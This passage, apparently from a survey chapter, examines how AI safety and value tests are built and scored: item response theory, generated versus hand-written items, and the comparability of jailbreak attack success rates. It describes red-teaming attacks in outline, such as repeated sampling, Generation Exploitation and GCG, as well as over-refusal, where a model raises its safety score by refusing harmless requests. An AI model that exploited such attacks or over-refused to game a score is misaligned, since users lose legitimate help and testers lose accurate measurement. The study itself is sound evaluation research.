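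Ayad and colleagues also asked 60 people, five in each country, to label short examples of the six behaviours in their study. The examples raised 11 questions of interpretation, and the majority answer was the same in all 12 countries for only one of them. For four, the majority in some countries said the behaviour was present and the majority in others said it was absent. With five people per country, one person changing their mind could sometimes reverse a majority, so the results for individual countries are uncertain.

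One of their examples of delusional sycophancy concerns *usog*, a Filipino folk explanation of illness. The chatbot rejects the explanation and names medical causes, but agrees to help the user log the symptoms and the visit they blame for them, to show to a doctor. Bloom's definition does not specify whether helping with the log counts as validating the belief. A tester has to specify this in the description of the behaviour, or the score will depend on the judge model's interpretation.

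## Item difficulty and items generated to match it

An elicitation rate depends on both the model's tendency to misbehave and how hard the scenarios push it. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from psychometrics, separates the two. It places models and items on one scale and uses the distance between them to predict whether a model will pass an item.

### The two-parameter model

In the version that most tests of safety and values use, the probability that a model passes an item is

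p = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(a − b)))

where a is the model's value conformity, b is the item's difficulty and c is its discrimination. A model whose conformity equals the difficulty passes half the time. Discrimination sets how steeply the chance of passing rises around that point.

Suppose two items ask a chatbot for its opinion of the same weak story. In the easy one (b = −2), the user invites criticism. In the hard one (b = 1), the user says a bad review will make them give up writing. If c = 2 for both, a chatbot with a = 0 gives an honest opinion 98% of the time on the easy item and 12% of the time on the hard one. If c = 0.5, the rates are 73% and 38%, so a pass or failure is weaker evidence of the chatbot's level.

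The tester estimates all the parameters together from a table of which models passed which items, normally by choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. The predictions depend only on the difference between a and b, so adding 2 to every a and every b changes none of them. Researchers therefore set the zero by convention, often near the average of the models in the study. A conformity of 1.3 shows where a model stands relative to those models, not how often it behaves well.

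Jiang and colleagues point out that a test of ability can anchor difficulty to the answers of thousands of people. Values have no such anchor, so an item is hard simply because most models fail it. Models can fail an item for reasons unrelated to values, and the formula still gives it a high b. Three items that the paper lists among the hardest are examples. In one, a user who lives where cannabis is illegal asks for help growing it at home, and seven of the eight models in the study helped. In another, someone who stole $500 expects to lose their job, and the model has to judge whether that expectation is reasonable. The right answer is yes, but most models answered no, apparently because stealing is wrong. In the third, a comment mentions a wife who works in wound care, and the model has to say whether "nurse" or "surgeon" fits the blank. Choosing either word counts as bias, and 74 of 80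 replies failed. But "wound care nurse" is an ordinary job title, so choosing "nurse" may reflect common usage more than prejudice.

### Information

Item response theory also shows how much a tester learns from one answer. The quantity is the *Fisher information*, which in this model equals

c²p(1 − p)

It is largest when p = 0.5, since an answer that the tester could have predicted adds little. With c = 2, it falls quickly as the item becomes too hard for the model:

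| Difficulty above the model's level | Chance of passing | Information | Items needed to equal one matched item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.07 | 14 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 0.01 | 101 |

The figures are the same for items that are too easy. Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the estimate of a is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Twenty-five matched items give a standard error of 0.2. With items three units too hard, the tester would need about 2,500 to get the same standard error.

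An attack that succeeds against every model may be an important finding, but it measures almost nothing, because it is so difficult for all of them that the tester knows each result in advance. A saturated dataset has the same problem because its items are too easy.

### Adaptive testing from a fixed pool

An adaptive test uses the formula to choose items from a pool whose parameters are already known. According to *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), people who make tests for humans usually find an item's difficulty by trying it out on test-takers, which is slow and costly, and an adaptive test needs enough items at every difficulty level. For tests of language models, testers try the items out on other models.

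The test starts from a middling estimate of a, gives the model the most informative item at that level, updates the estimate from the answer and repeats. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes ATLAS, which picks at random from the five most informative items so that it doesn't lean too heavily on one type. It gives each model at least 30 items and stops once the standard error is small enough. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, estimates from 41 items differed from those based on all 5,600 by 0.157 on average. Li and colleagues estimated the item parameters from the answers of more than 3,000 models, and they tested abilities, not values.

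A pool of test items may have none at certain levels of difficulty. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps in 25 ability benchmarks. If a model improves only at a difficulty the benchmark lacks, its score doesn't change, and repeating the test won't reveal the improvement. To narrow the gaps, they rewrote existing questions to the missing difficulty. Adding three such questions to a benchmark reduced the combined width of its three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

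### How GETA writes items to order

GETA, short for Generative Evolving Testing of vAlues, replaces the pool with a generator. Jiang and colleagues began with 15,000 items from 12 existing datasets, including ETHICS and RealToxicityPrompts, with 5,000 each for social bias, ethics and toxicity. They used eight models' answers to these items to train an estimator of a, b and c and an item generator. The generator, based on Meta's Llama 3 8B, learns to write items with a given difficulty and discrimination.

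The estimator is *variational*. It produces a range of plausible values for each parameter, rather than a single best-fitting value, and pulls that range towards a standard bell curve. This makes a few odd answers less likely to produce an extreme result.

The test then runs as follows:

1. Every model answers 50 existing items of medium difficulty, and the estimator gives each model a first value of a.
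2. For each model, the generator writes 100 new items with a target difficulty equal to the model's current estimate, where an answer is most informative.
3. All eight models answer every new item four times. A model passes an item only if none of its four replies violates the value. The estimator uses these results to recalibrate the items, that is, to work out how difficult they really are.
4. The ten items closest to the target count towards the model's score. Items that missed by a wide margin become training data for the generator, labelled with their real parameters. Once 640 have accumulated, the generator trains on them.
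5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model has been through ten rounds.

Each model's score rests on about 150 items, but GETA requires more replies in total than running all its source items would. For one type of value, ten rounds of 100 items for each of eight models make 8,000 new items. All eight models answer each item four times, which gives 256,000 replies. Running the 5,000 source items in the same way takes 160,000. The reason to use GETA is therefore the difficulty and freshness of its items.

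Recalibration matters because a language model doesn't reliably produce items of the requested difficulty. Jiang and colleagues requested bias items at 25 difficulty levels and measured how often two models failed them. The correlation between intended and measured difficulty was at least 0.90 for GETA's generator, but ranged from −0.44 to 0.11 for three models, including GPT-4o, that had only instructions and ten examples.

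A more recent attempt relies on written descriptions of each level. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, had GPT-4o write 8,376 items for 28 tendencies, ten of them the Schwartz values. Each item targets a stated range on a scale from −3 to +3. GPT-5.1 then rated the items without seeing the targets. Its ratings matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of the items and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. These figures show how well two models agree in reading a rubric. Establishing whether the items are as hard as intended requires answers from tested models.

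### What happened to the rankings

The eight models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Orca 2, two Mistral models and two sizes of Llama 2. All have long been superseded, so their scores are now useful only as evidence about the method. Jiang and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the best model in each comparison gets 1 and the worst gets 0, regardless of how well either actually behaved.

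The most striking change was in bias, where the smallest Llama 2 model came last on the static items and first under GETA. The researchers found that it made a biased choice in 39.67% of its replies, compared with 80.91% for the 70-billion-parameter version. They suggest that the larger model was following instructions too faithfully, since each item is a request to choose between two words and a model can pass only by declining. If so, the items partly measure willingness to refuse a badly framed question.

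GETA's scoring adds another uncertainty, because a trained classifier decides which answers are right for ethics items about commonsense morality. This classifier was correct only 66% of the time on the harder test items in ETHICS. A generator that learns from items that models fail may also learn to produce items that the classifier gets wrong.

### Items from two red-teaming systems

Jiang and colleagues also used two red-teaming systems as item generators. GPTFuzzer repeatedly alters prompts that have worked before, and SAP has a language model imitate successful attacks. All the models scored close to zero on the items from both systems. This floor effect, the counterpart of saturation, makes it impossible to rank the models. GETA adjusts the difficulty of its items to each model's level, and the same models' scores differed more on those items.

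The set-up made this result likely. Both systems started from 75 prompts that had already caused GPT-3.5 to fail, and both ran until they had collected 150 "effective" prompts. A set of only successful prompts will look very hard, so the comparison doesn't show that red-teaming cannot supply useful items. A tester could calibrate every prompt the search tried, including the unsuccessful ones, and keep items with a range of difficulties. *Jailbreak Distillation* similarly found that its weaker attacks separated more pairs of models than its strongest ones.

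### How much generation adds

To test validity, Jiang and colleagues correlated GETA's scores with three other measures: published safety leaderboards, unseen items similar to the training data, and *out-of-distribution* items, which come from datasets unlike the training data. They converted each correlation r to (r + 1)/2, so 1 is perfect agreement, 0.5 is no relation and 0 is a perfect reversal. They then removed parts of GETA to see which ones mattered:

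| Version | Leaderboards | Unseen items | Out-of-distribution items | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GETA | 0.890 | 0.944 | 0.793 | 0.875 |
| Fixed pool in place of the generator | 0.864 | 0.878 | 0.834 | 0.859 |
| Ordinary estimator in place of the variational one | 0.431 | 0.527 | 0.505 | 0.488 |
| Both replacements | 0.643 | 0.847 | 0.786 | 0.759 |

Removing GETA's generator lowers overall validity from 0.875 to 0.859 but raises validity on out-of-distribution items. Removing the variational estimator lowers overall validity to 0.488, which is equivalent to a correlation of about −0.02. So most of GETA's advantage comes from better statistical estimation, which a tester could apply to existing items.

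With the ordinary estimator, adding the generator lowers validity from 0.759 to 0.488, probably because poor estimates make the generator target the wrong difficulty and then train on wrong labels. Overall validity with this combination was 0.74 on bias, 0.55 on toxicity and only 0.17 on ethics, where the ranking was nearly reversed.

With the variational estimator, generating items raised overall validity on bias from 0.820 to 0.916 but lowered it slightly on ethics (from 0.911 to 0.890) and toxicity (from 0.845 to 0.820). Jiang and colleagues take the overall drop without generation as a sign that the static items were not challenging enough. That is doubtful for bias, where generation helped most, because the hardest bias items in the pool had difficulties of 4.8 to 5.4, while the estimates of a in the paper's worked examples for bias run only from about 0.5 to 3.2. The pool may have had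 too few items at those levels, or the models may have seen the old items in training, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Eight models and two leaderboards

All these comparisons rest on very few models. For toxicity, the correlation between GETA and the leaderboards was 0.58 before rescaling, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.46 to 0.95. For bias, it was 0.89, with an interval from 0.26 to 0.99. Intervals this wide imply that only about five of the eight models appeared in the leaderboard comparison. With so few models, a difference of 0.016 between two versions of GETA is too small to show that either is better. The drop to 0.488 is much larger, but it also comes from a single set of eight models.

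Item parameters are also unreliable when estimated from few models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) explains that if an item divides the models perfectly, its best-fitting discrimination is infinite, and if nearly all models pass or fail it, its difficulty drifts towards infinity. The problem persisted even with 192 models. When the researchers picked the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items using half the models and checked them on the other half, the items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Adding mild assumptions about plausible parameter values raised the figure to 68%. GETA's variational estimator makes similar assumptions, which may be why the estimator matters so much with eight models.

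GETA may hardly measure discrimination. As the paper describes it, the component that estimates item parameters receives a set of passes and failures that aren't labelled by model. If that is right, an item that only the four best models pass gets the same discrimination estimate as one that only the four worst pass, although the first is a good item and the second is probably faulty.

Sun and colleagues found that 12 models were enough for stable estimates, but they used a simpler formula that gives every item the same discrimination. This simplification fits safety items poorly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested it on eight safety benchmarks and rejected it on all of them, because discrimination varied about tenfold within each.

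The measures used to check GETA also have weaknesses. GETA's generator wrote the "unseen" items, which another model then paraphrased, so the high figure of 0.944 partly reflects GETA's consistency with its own items. The leaderboards, from the company Enkrypt AI and the academic project DecodingTrust, are more independent but do not always agree. An ordinary adaptive test of bias scored 0.76 against Enkrypt AI's leaderboard and 0.07 against DecodingTrust's. GETA scored above 0.9 against both, so much of its lead on bias comes from the comparison with DecodingTrust. DecodingTrust's toxicity test is also built on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset that Jiang and colleagues consider outdated. On ethics, plain averages over the static items agreed with the leaderboard slightly better than GETA did.

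As another check, five people experienced with language models compared the models' replies in pairs. Their rankings correlated with GETA's at 0.83 for bias, 0.93 for commonsense ethics and 0.95 for toxicity. For ordinary adaptive testing from the fixed pool, the correlations were 0.74, 0.92 and 0.96, so generation again made a difference only for bias. The static averages did far worse, but their figure of −0.89 for commonsense ethics is suspect because the eight models' static and adaptive scores on those items correlate at about 0.8. The judges cannot have agreed strongly with one set of scores and disagreed strongly with the other unless they rated only some of the models or the sign is wrong.

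### Is value conformity one scale?

The two-parameter model gives each language model a single score and assumes that a higher score is better. Jiang and colleagues fit a separate scale for each type of value. A single score would have hidden differences in their results, since the small Llama 2 model ranked first on bias and toxicity but last on ethics. They note that values, unlike many abilities, rarely transfer from one type to another.

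Even safety alone is hard to measure on one scale. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the levels of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and looked for common factors. One factor fitted the data badly and explained 47% of the variation, while three explained 77%. They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on a test of whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful. A model can therefore raise its average score by refusing more requests of every kind.

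The third factor is the least certain. It rests on AdvBench and a health benchmark, the only two of the eight that score replies by searching for set phrases, so it may reflect the scoring method rather than a trait of the models. The researchers say they cannot clearly decide between two factors and three.

The assumption that more is better raises a separate difficulty. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that it suits abilities but not tendencies, where both too much and too little can cause failure. A model that avoids every risk makes poor decisions, and so does a reckless one. They give each item a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂ and multiply two logistic curves. Apart from a scaling factor, the chance of success is

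p = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(a − b₁))) × 1 / (1 + exp(−c(b₂ − a)))

This is high when the model's tendency a lies between the limits, and it decreases as a moves beyond either one. If b₂ is infinite, so that no tendency is too high, the formula reduces to the two-parameter model.

A defender of the simpler model could reply that value conformity is already defined as doing the right thing, so a language model cannot have too much of it. A test of flattery would then count both gushing praise and needless cruelty as failures. This definition is consistent, but the resulting score doesn't show the direction of the error. A chatbot that overpraises beginners could get the same score as one that is needlessly cruel to them, although their developers would need to make opposite corrections. A scale that measured the amount of praise, with an acceptable range for each item, would place the two chatbots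 at opposite ends.

### Adaptive tests that need no new items

Recent studies have applied adaptive testing to existing safety datasets without generating new items. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested it on six datasets, each with 29 to 82 models. They counted how many items it took to rank ten held-out models with a rank correlation of 0.90 to the full dataset's ranking. It took six of the 5,694 items in AIR-Bench 2024, and 51 items from a set of 1,000 human-written attacks from Anthropic.

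Choosing items carefully is often only slightly better than choosing them at random. On HarmBench, 17 random items did as well as 17 carefully chosen ones. On a multiple-choice dataset called SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 first, after about 556 of 11,435 items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that ten adaptive items estimated the full score on three benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones, but at 50 items random selection matched or beat the adaptive method on five of their eight benchmarks. A tester who can collect a few hundred replies per model gains little from adaptive selection.

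Spagliardi and colleagues also report that item response theory separates models whose raw scores are clustered near the top. On the Anthropic set, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, and their estimated levels ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this spread comes from the change of scale, because the logistic curve stretches the top of the range and makes gaps there easier to see. Raw counts already distinguish these models, since a score of 0.957 on 1,000 items means 43 failures and a score of 0.999 means one. The models' rankings by estimated level and by raw score were nearly identical on every dataset.

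These methods inherit any flaws in the item pool. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that a short test that reproduces a full benchmark's results shows only that the benchmark has redundant items, not that it predicts safe behaviour in use or that the same items will still separate future models. Spagliardi and colleagues add that an item's difficulty and discrimination are not fixed but depend on the group of models tested.

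Every pool also has a hardest item, and once new models pass it reliably, selecting items from the pool more carefully cannot help. The tester then needs new items, but only at the top of the difficulty scale.

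## How generated items differ from hand-written ones

People or a language model can write new test items. Items from the two sources may differ in subject, wording, difficulty, variety and cost, and in how often the scoring key is right. Studies that compare them seldom give people and models the same instructions, so it is often unclear whether a difference comes from who wrote the items or from the instructions.

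### Are the labels right?

The first large study of this kind was *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic. They generated 154 datasets, 133 of which test whether a model claims a certain trait, opinion or goal, such as agreeableness, a religious belief or a wish for power. For each of the 133, a model wrote statements that someone with the trait would endorse and statements they would reject. A second model estimated how likely each statement's label (endorse or reject) was to be right, and the researchers kept the statements with the most confident labels. Crowdworkers checked samples and agreed with 95.7% of the labels.

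A model can write statements that fit a label, but the figure doesn't measure how varied those statements are. A set of 1,000 correctly labelled statements about power could all concern politics. The filter also favours obvious statements, because the classifier gives them the highest confidence scores. Every item tests what the model says about itself, which is a poor guide to what it does.

The researchers also collected multiple-choice questions from crowdworkers for 16 topics related to advanced AI, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. Raters agreed with the labels on the model-written questions about as often as with those on the human-written ones, and sometimes more often. The model-written questions were weakest on complex topics, where the generator has to understand an idea to write a sound question about it.

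Newer models also make few gross errors, though the exact rate is hard to determine. In *BenchBench* (2026), a study of how well models write benchmarks in general, two people audited 150 generated items. Among the 146 that both labelled, at least one person found a fatal flaw in five (3.4%), but both flagged only one of the five. Some of the flags were therefore probably false alarms, or the checkers missed flaws, or both.

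### Two sets of power-seeking questions

In 2024, another group of researchers compared the human-written and model-written questions on the 16 AI-risk topics. People wrote about a third of the 24,500 questions, and a model wrote the rest. If both sets for a topic measure the same thing, a model should answer them similarly. On average, the rate of answers showing the behaviour differed between the two sets by 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. The largest gap was in power-seeking, where Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

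The questions also differed. The researchers converted each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning, reduced the lists to two dimensions and plotted them. The human-written and model-written questions about power formed separate clusters, which a straight line could divide with 99% accuracy. Yet the researchers had trouble telling the two kinds apart when they read questions drawn at random. A language model compared samples from the two clusters and suggested that they differed in formality, readability, real-world setting and topic.

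Some of the separation may come from formatting. The human-written items all had the same layout, while the model-written ones had varied headings and sometimes stray code. A few had "(CORRECT)" or "(DON'T PICK THIS)" beside an answer. Others had no question, and some questions appeared more than ten times.

### What the gap shows

Either one set is faulty or the two sets measure different things under one name. There is evidence for both.

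The most serious fault is in the answer key, which the researchers found was entirely reversed for two topics, power-seeking and wealth-seeking. If they calculated Haiku's scores before correcting the key, this error explains most of the famous gap. Reversing the 88% gives 12%, which is 13 points below the human-written result instead of 63 points above it. The average gaps are safer evidence, because an error in two of the 16 topics could not easily produce all of them. The differences were statistically significant in 14 topics.

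Other items are keyed correctly but may not measure the intended trait. In one model-written question, the model has won a magazine's award for machines and is offered a chance to speak to influential people. In the answer labeled power-seeking, the model accepts and says that AI has an important role in society. A model could choose this answer because accepting is polite, or because prizewinners normally speak to audiences.

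The attempt to close the gap gives evidence that the two kinds of questions differ in subject. The researchers extracted the common topics in the human-written questions, which included supervising others, being a powerful person and the US presidency, and had a newer model write questions on those topics. The gap in answers fell to 2–3 points, and the accuracy of the dividing line fell from 99% to 70%. The newer model also made fewer mistakes, which means the topics were not the only change, but the researchers could not get the gap that low without specifying the topics.

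The two sets probably sampled different situations, and faulty items probably distorted the comparison. For example, a model may decline to run a country but accept a seat on a committee. Neither set gives the right figure for "power-seeking" until someone specifies which situations the term covers. To find out how much of the difference comes from faulty items, a tester could remove those with hints or wrong answer keys and compare the two sets topic by topic.

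Sets can also disagree in this way when they draw on similar sources. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, ran 13 open models on five benchmarks of harmful requests whose categories all come from AI companies' usage policies. The benchmarks' rankings of the models had an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. Within a single benchmark, the ranking for privacy correlated at 0.69 with the rankings for other categories. A model's privacy score on one benchmark was therefore a better guide to its scores in that benchmark's other categories than to its privacy scores on other benchmarks. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched the categories by name, but the benchmarks evidently included different requests under "privacy" or judged the replies by different standards.

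The form of an item also affects how models respond. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), all 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale on a questionnaire, but most tended towards impulsive choices in scenarios based on the same statements.

### Writing better generated items

The 2024 researchers had a language model grade every question from 1 to 10 for relevance, clarity and correct labels, rather than treating the human-written questions as a standard to copy. The model-written questions averaged 8.1, the human-written ones 7.2, and the examples Anthropic's own researchers had written for the generator 7.5.

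Their new method uses a stronger generator, which is given five hand-written examples and explains what each question is for before writing it. It writes 40 questions at a time, which reduces duplicates, and each batch has a randomly chosen framing, such as an everyday situation or a moral dilemma. A grading model from a different company then scores the questions, and the researchers discard any that score below 7.

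They also tried limit testing, in which a model answers each question twice, once in the most power-seeking way it can and once in the least. If it cannot produce both answers, the question may be confusing or mislabelled, or the model may be refusing the instruction. Some questions about self-awareness failed because the answer meant to show a lack of it was something a human would say, such as that they like spicy food, and models would not claim this even when told to.

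The new questions averaged 8.1 before the discards, the same as the old model-written ones, and 8.5 afterwards. Some of that increase was guaranteed, because the researchers filtered the questions by the same score they reported. The better instructions reduced errors but hardly changed the variety of the questions. One measure of how widely the questions spread in meaning rose by 2.9% on average, and another, of how evenly they spread, fell by 1%.

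### The effect of the brief

*AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the subject of generated items depends on what the generator is asked for. AART is a Google method for testing a new product before launch. A language model first lists the kinds of harm, text formats and regions that matter for the product. Developers can edit these lists and choose how many prompts of each kind they want. The model then combines entries from the lists into prompts and labels each prompt with the entries it used.

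Automated generation produced 3,269 prompts for an imaginary writing tool with users around the world. The researchers counted 38 keywords for dangerous activities and 41 for regions per 100 prompts, compared with about three and two per 100 in Anthropic's 38,961 prompts from human red-teamers.

These figures show that a developer who reuses an old human-written set for a new product could miss most of what matters there. They are not evidence that people write narrower prompts, because the keywords came from the same lists that the generator had worked from, and the human red-teamers were testing a different product with no instruction to mention regions. A second automated method, which also had no such instruction, produced no region keywords.

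Radharapu and colleagues also read 120 of the prompts and judged 92.5% of them useful for testing. Nearly all mentioned the intended harm and region, but only 85% made sensible use of a text format. Coverage was uneven, with five regions making up 53.4% of region mentions and 13 formats appearing only once each. Some prompts, such as a request for a poem about hate crimes in Polynesia, could be innocent, in which case a model that writes the poem has not failed.

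Human and model red-teamers usually get different kinds of instructions, even when they are looking for the same harm. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 manual and 190 automated red-teaming approaches. Models are typically assigned a role and often told that no ethical limits apply, while people are typically given an objective and often a list of things they must not do. These instructions alone could cause a difference between a human-written and a generated set.

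Feffer and colleagues then used a single attacking model to test how much the instructions matter. They adapted five sets of instructions from real exercises for people, changing the harm each one named and how precisely it was named. The 45 resulting versions produced 22,500 attacks on five models. Very broad and very specific instructions both led to more successful attacks than those in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they included definitions of it. These last two findings are less certain, because the examples and definitions came from the five original texts, which differed in many other ways.

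The rule for choosing which prompts to keep may matter as much as who wrote them. Khan and Hadfield-Menell used several benchmarks' scoring methods on the replies to each of four prompt sets and compared the results. The methods agreed most on StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, whose makers had selected requests with specific, checkable answers. They agreed least on HarmEval, whose makers had kept prompts that Perspective API rated as highly toxic. HEx-PHI, which people and software built together, fell in the middle. This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing construction methods on current safety tests, but it covers only four sets, which differ in more than their selection rules, and none is a generated copy of another.

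### Easier questions in a reading test

To compare generated and hand-written items made to the same brief, one has to look outside tests of values. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo recreate parts of two reading tests that crowdworkers had written. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what a negation implies, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities in a passage. Both include sets of near-identical questions or passages with different answers, so a model cannot do well by spotting surface patterns.

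The crowdworkers' instructions worked badly as prompts. The researchers revised the prompts many times, generated several candidates for each passage, and ran them through a series of automatic filters. One of the researchers then judged 72.8% of the generated CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the generated DROP questions valid. Sixteen language processing researchers compared generated and human-written items without knowing which was which, and they preferred the generated ones in most categories. Each category had only about 30 comparisons, so several of the differences could be due to chance. They also judged only 58.1% of the original CondaQA questions valid, compared with 64.5% of the generated ones.

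For the test of difficulty, the researchers kept only generated items that one of them had judged valid and on whose answers at least two of three people agreed. Five models then took both versions:

| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
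| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model did better on the generated questions. The models' ranking also changed, with GPT-4o moving from last to first on CondaQA. Gill and colleagues suggest that the generated items follow the guidelines closely but lack the variety and quirks of human writing. The human-written CondaQA questions were also much longer than the generated ones.

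The gap on DROP probably overstates the effect of who wrote the questions. DROP's makers had accepted only questions that an earlier model could not answer, and the generated questions were not filtered this way. The human-written sample was also unusually hard. Llama scored 50.5 on it but 70.9 on the larger pool it came from, which is close to its 74.6 on the generated questions. The CondaQA results do not have these problems, but the difference there is smaller and nearly disappears for Llama. On the strictest measure, which requires a model to answer correctly for all four versions of a passage, Llama did worse on the generated items (36.4%) than on the human-written ones (51.2%).

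A translation study suggests one reason generated questions might be easy. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three models write texts in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. The models translated these texts better when the generator also had to supply a reference translation than when it wrote only the text, apparently because the generators avoided passages they could not translate. The generated texts also had a less varied vocabulary than human-written ones, despite instructions to vary topic, length and style. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated itself heavily in 22.3% of its texts. Models write far more fluently in English, so these problems should be milder in an English test of values.

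### Why values may be different

A reading question is hard when it takes several steps of reasoning to answer, and a generator may struggle to write one that it could not answer itself. The difficulty of a value item comes instead from tempting the model or hiding what is at stake. For example, a generator can easily ask for an opinion of a weak story, even if it would respond with flattery itself. Search can make value items so hard that every model fails them.

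The filters also work differently. Gill and colleagues could discard a reading question when people disagreed about the answer, because disagreement suggested the question was ambiguous. In a test of values, the same rule would remove most real conflicts, as it did in ETHICS. "Easier" also has no clear meaning for a conflict item, because the item has no right answer. The nearest equivalent to an easy item is a one-sided dilemma, in which almost every model makes the same choice.

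One part of the result may well carry over to tests of values. A generator that follows its brief closely tends to write items that plainly display whatever the brief asked for. In a reading test, that makes the relevant sentence easy to find. In a test of flattery, it could produce items that get full marks for relevance but measure very little, such as one where the user announces that they want honesty, or where the user's story is so bad that no model would praise it.

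### Cost and mixed authorship

Generating the reading questions cost a fraction of what the original crowdsourcing had, but checking them was expensive. One researcher assessed 421 generated questions and 926 edited passages or questions by hand, and collecting 1,242 answers from other people cost $1,744. Small checks could not replace this work. All 16 questions that the final DROP prompt produced in a first trial were valid, but in a larger trial only 88.7% were. If the true rate is 88.7%, all the questions in a sample of 16 will be valid about one time in seven.

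Drafting test items now takes little effort, but checking them still takes a lot, so many tests split the work between software and people. For *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), software generated 4,335 tasks in which values conflict, along with the simulated environments and scoring rules, and experts then refined each one. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) instead starts with prompts from an existing safety benchmark. People match them to the claims in a developer's safety report, and software generates variations on each prompt. In one example based on a claim about Claude Opus 4.8, the model's refusals were inconsistent across related versions of a request, which the original prompt alone would not have revealed. Human and software writing can be compared within such sets only if the makers also keep each item as it was before the other party changed it.

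## What a success rate measures and when two can be compared

Researchers usually compare models, or human-written and generated items, by the difference between two percentages. Suppose an automated red-teamer tries to get two chatbots to flatter users, and succeeds on 65% of its goals with the first and 40% with the second. Concluding that the first chatbot flatters more requires further premises. Chouldechova and colleagues set out these premises for attack success rates, using jailbreaks as their main example.

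### The argument, premise by premise

1. A success rate is an estimate. The tester wants to know how a model responds to a whole class of requests but tries only some of them. The underlying quantity is the *estimand*, here the probability that an attack achieves its goal.
2. A *threat model* and a counting rule define the estimand. The threat model specifies a distribution of goals (what attackers want, and how often), a success criterion (which replies really are failures) and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows about the model. The counting rule specifies how many tries the attacker gets at each goal and how many of them have to work.
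3. Two rates support a comparison only if it makes sense to compare their estimands. Chouldechova and colleagues call this *conceptual coherence*.
4. Each rate must also be a valid measurement of its estimand. In practice a list of requests stands in for the distribution of goals and a judge stands in for the success criterion, and either can be a poor substitute.

They illustrate conceptual coherence with a drug trial. If 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the old one, the new drug looks better. But if the first figure counts survivors after two years and the second after three, the figures don't show which drug is better, however many patients took part.

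A success rate can be precisely defined and still be useless. If a tester defined an undesirable reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus", a judge could apply the definition without error, but the resulting rate would not measure safety.

### How many tries the attacker gets

An attack success rate counts goals, and studies differ in how many tries they allow at each goal. If one try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

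1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

A prompt that works 1% of the time therefore works at least once in 392 tries with probability 0.98.

Generation Exploitation is an attack that varies the settings controlling how random a model's replies are. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for a string of characters to add to the request. The paper that introduced Generation Exploitation reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG on Meta's Llama 2 13B. But Generation Exploitation drew eight replies at each of 49 settings, and one success among those 392 replies was essentially enough. GCG spent 500 steps improving its string and then got a single reply. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but these two rates can't establish that.

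Chouldechova and colleagues then checked whether the settings or the extra tries accounted for the success. They drew 49 replies to each prompt at every setting. The average chance of success on one try stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings, while the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random. More randomness made some prompts less likely to succeed, but it raised many others from almost no chance of success to a small one, which can be enough to produce a success over repeated tries.

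The same effect can reverse a ranking. Suppose one attack always works on 40 of 100 goals and never on the rest, while another works 10% of the time on every goal. With one try per goal, the first attack leads 40% to 10%. With 15 tries, it trails 40% to 79%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case against GPT-4.1 mini, in which an attack that makes small random changes to the text was behind on the first try and ahead by the fifteenth.

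Feng and colleagues treat success within N tries as a separate measure and predict it from a limited number of tries. They assume that the chance of success varies from goal to goal according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and use those tries to estimate its shape. From 100 tries per goal, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. Their method doesn't correct the judge's mistakes, so it predicts the success rate the judge would report after 1,000 tries, which may differ from the true rate.

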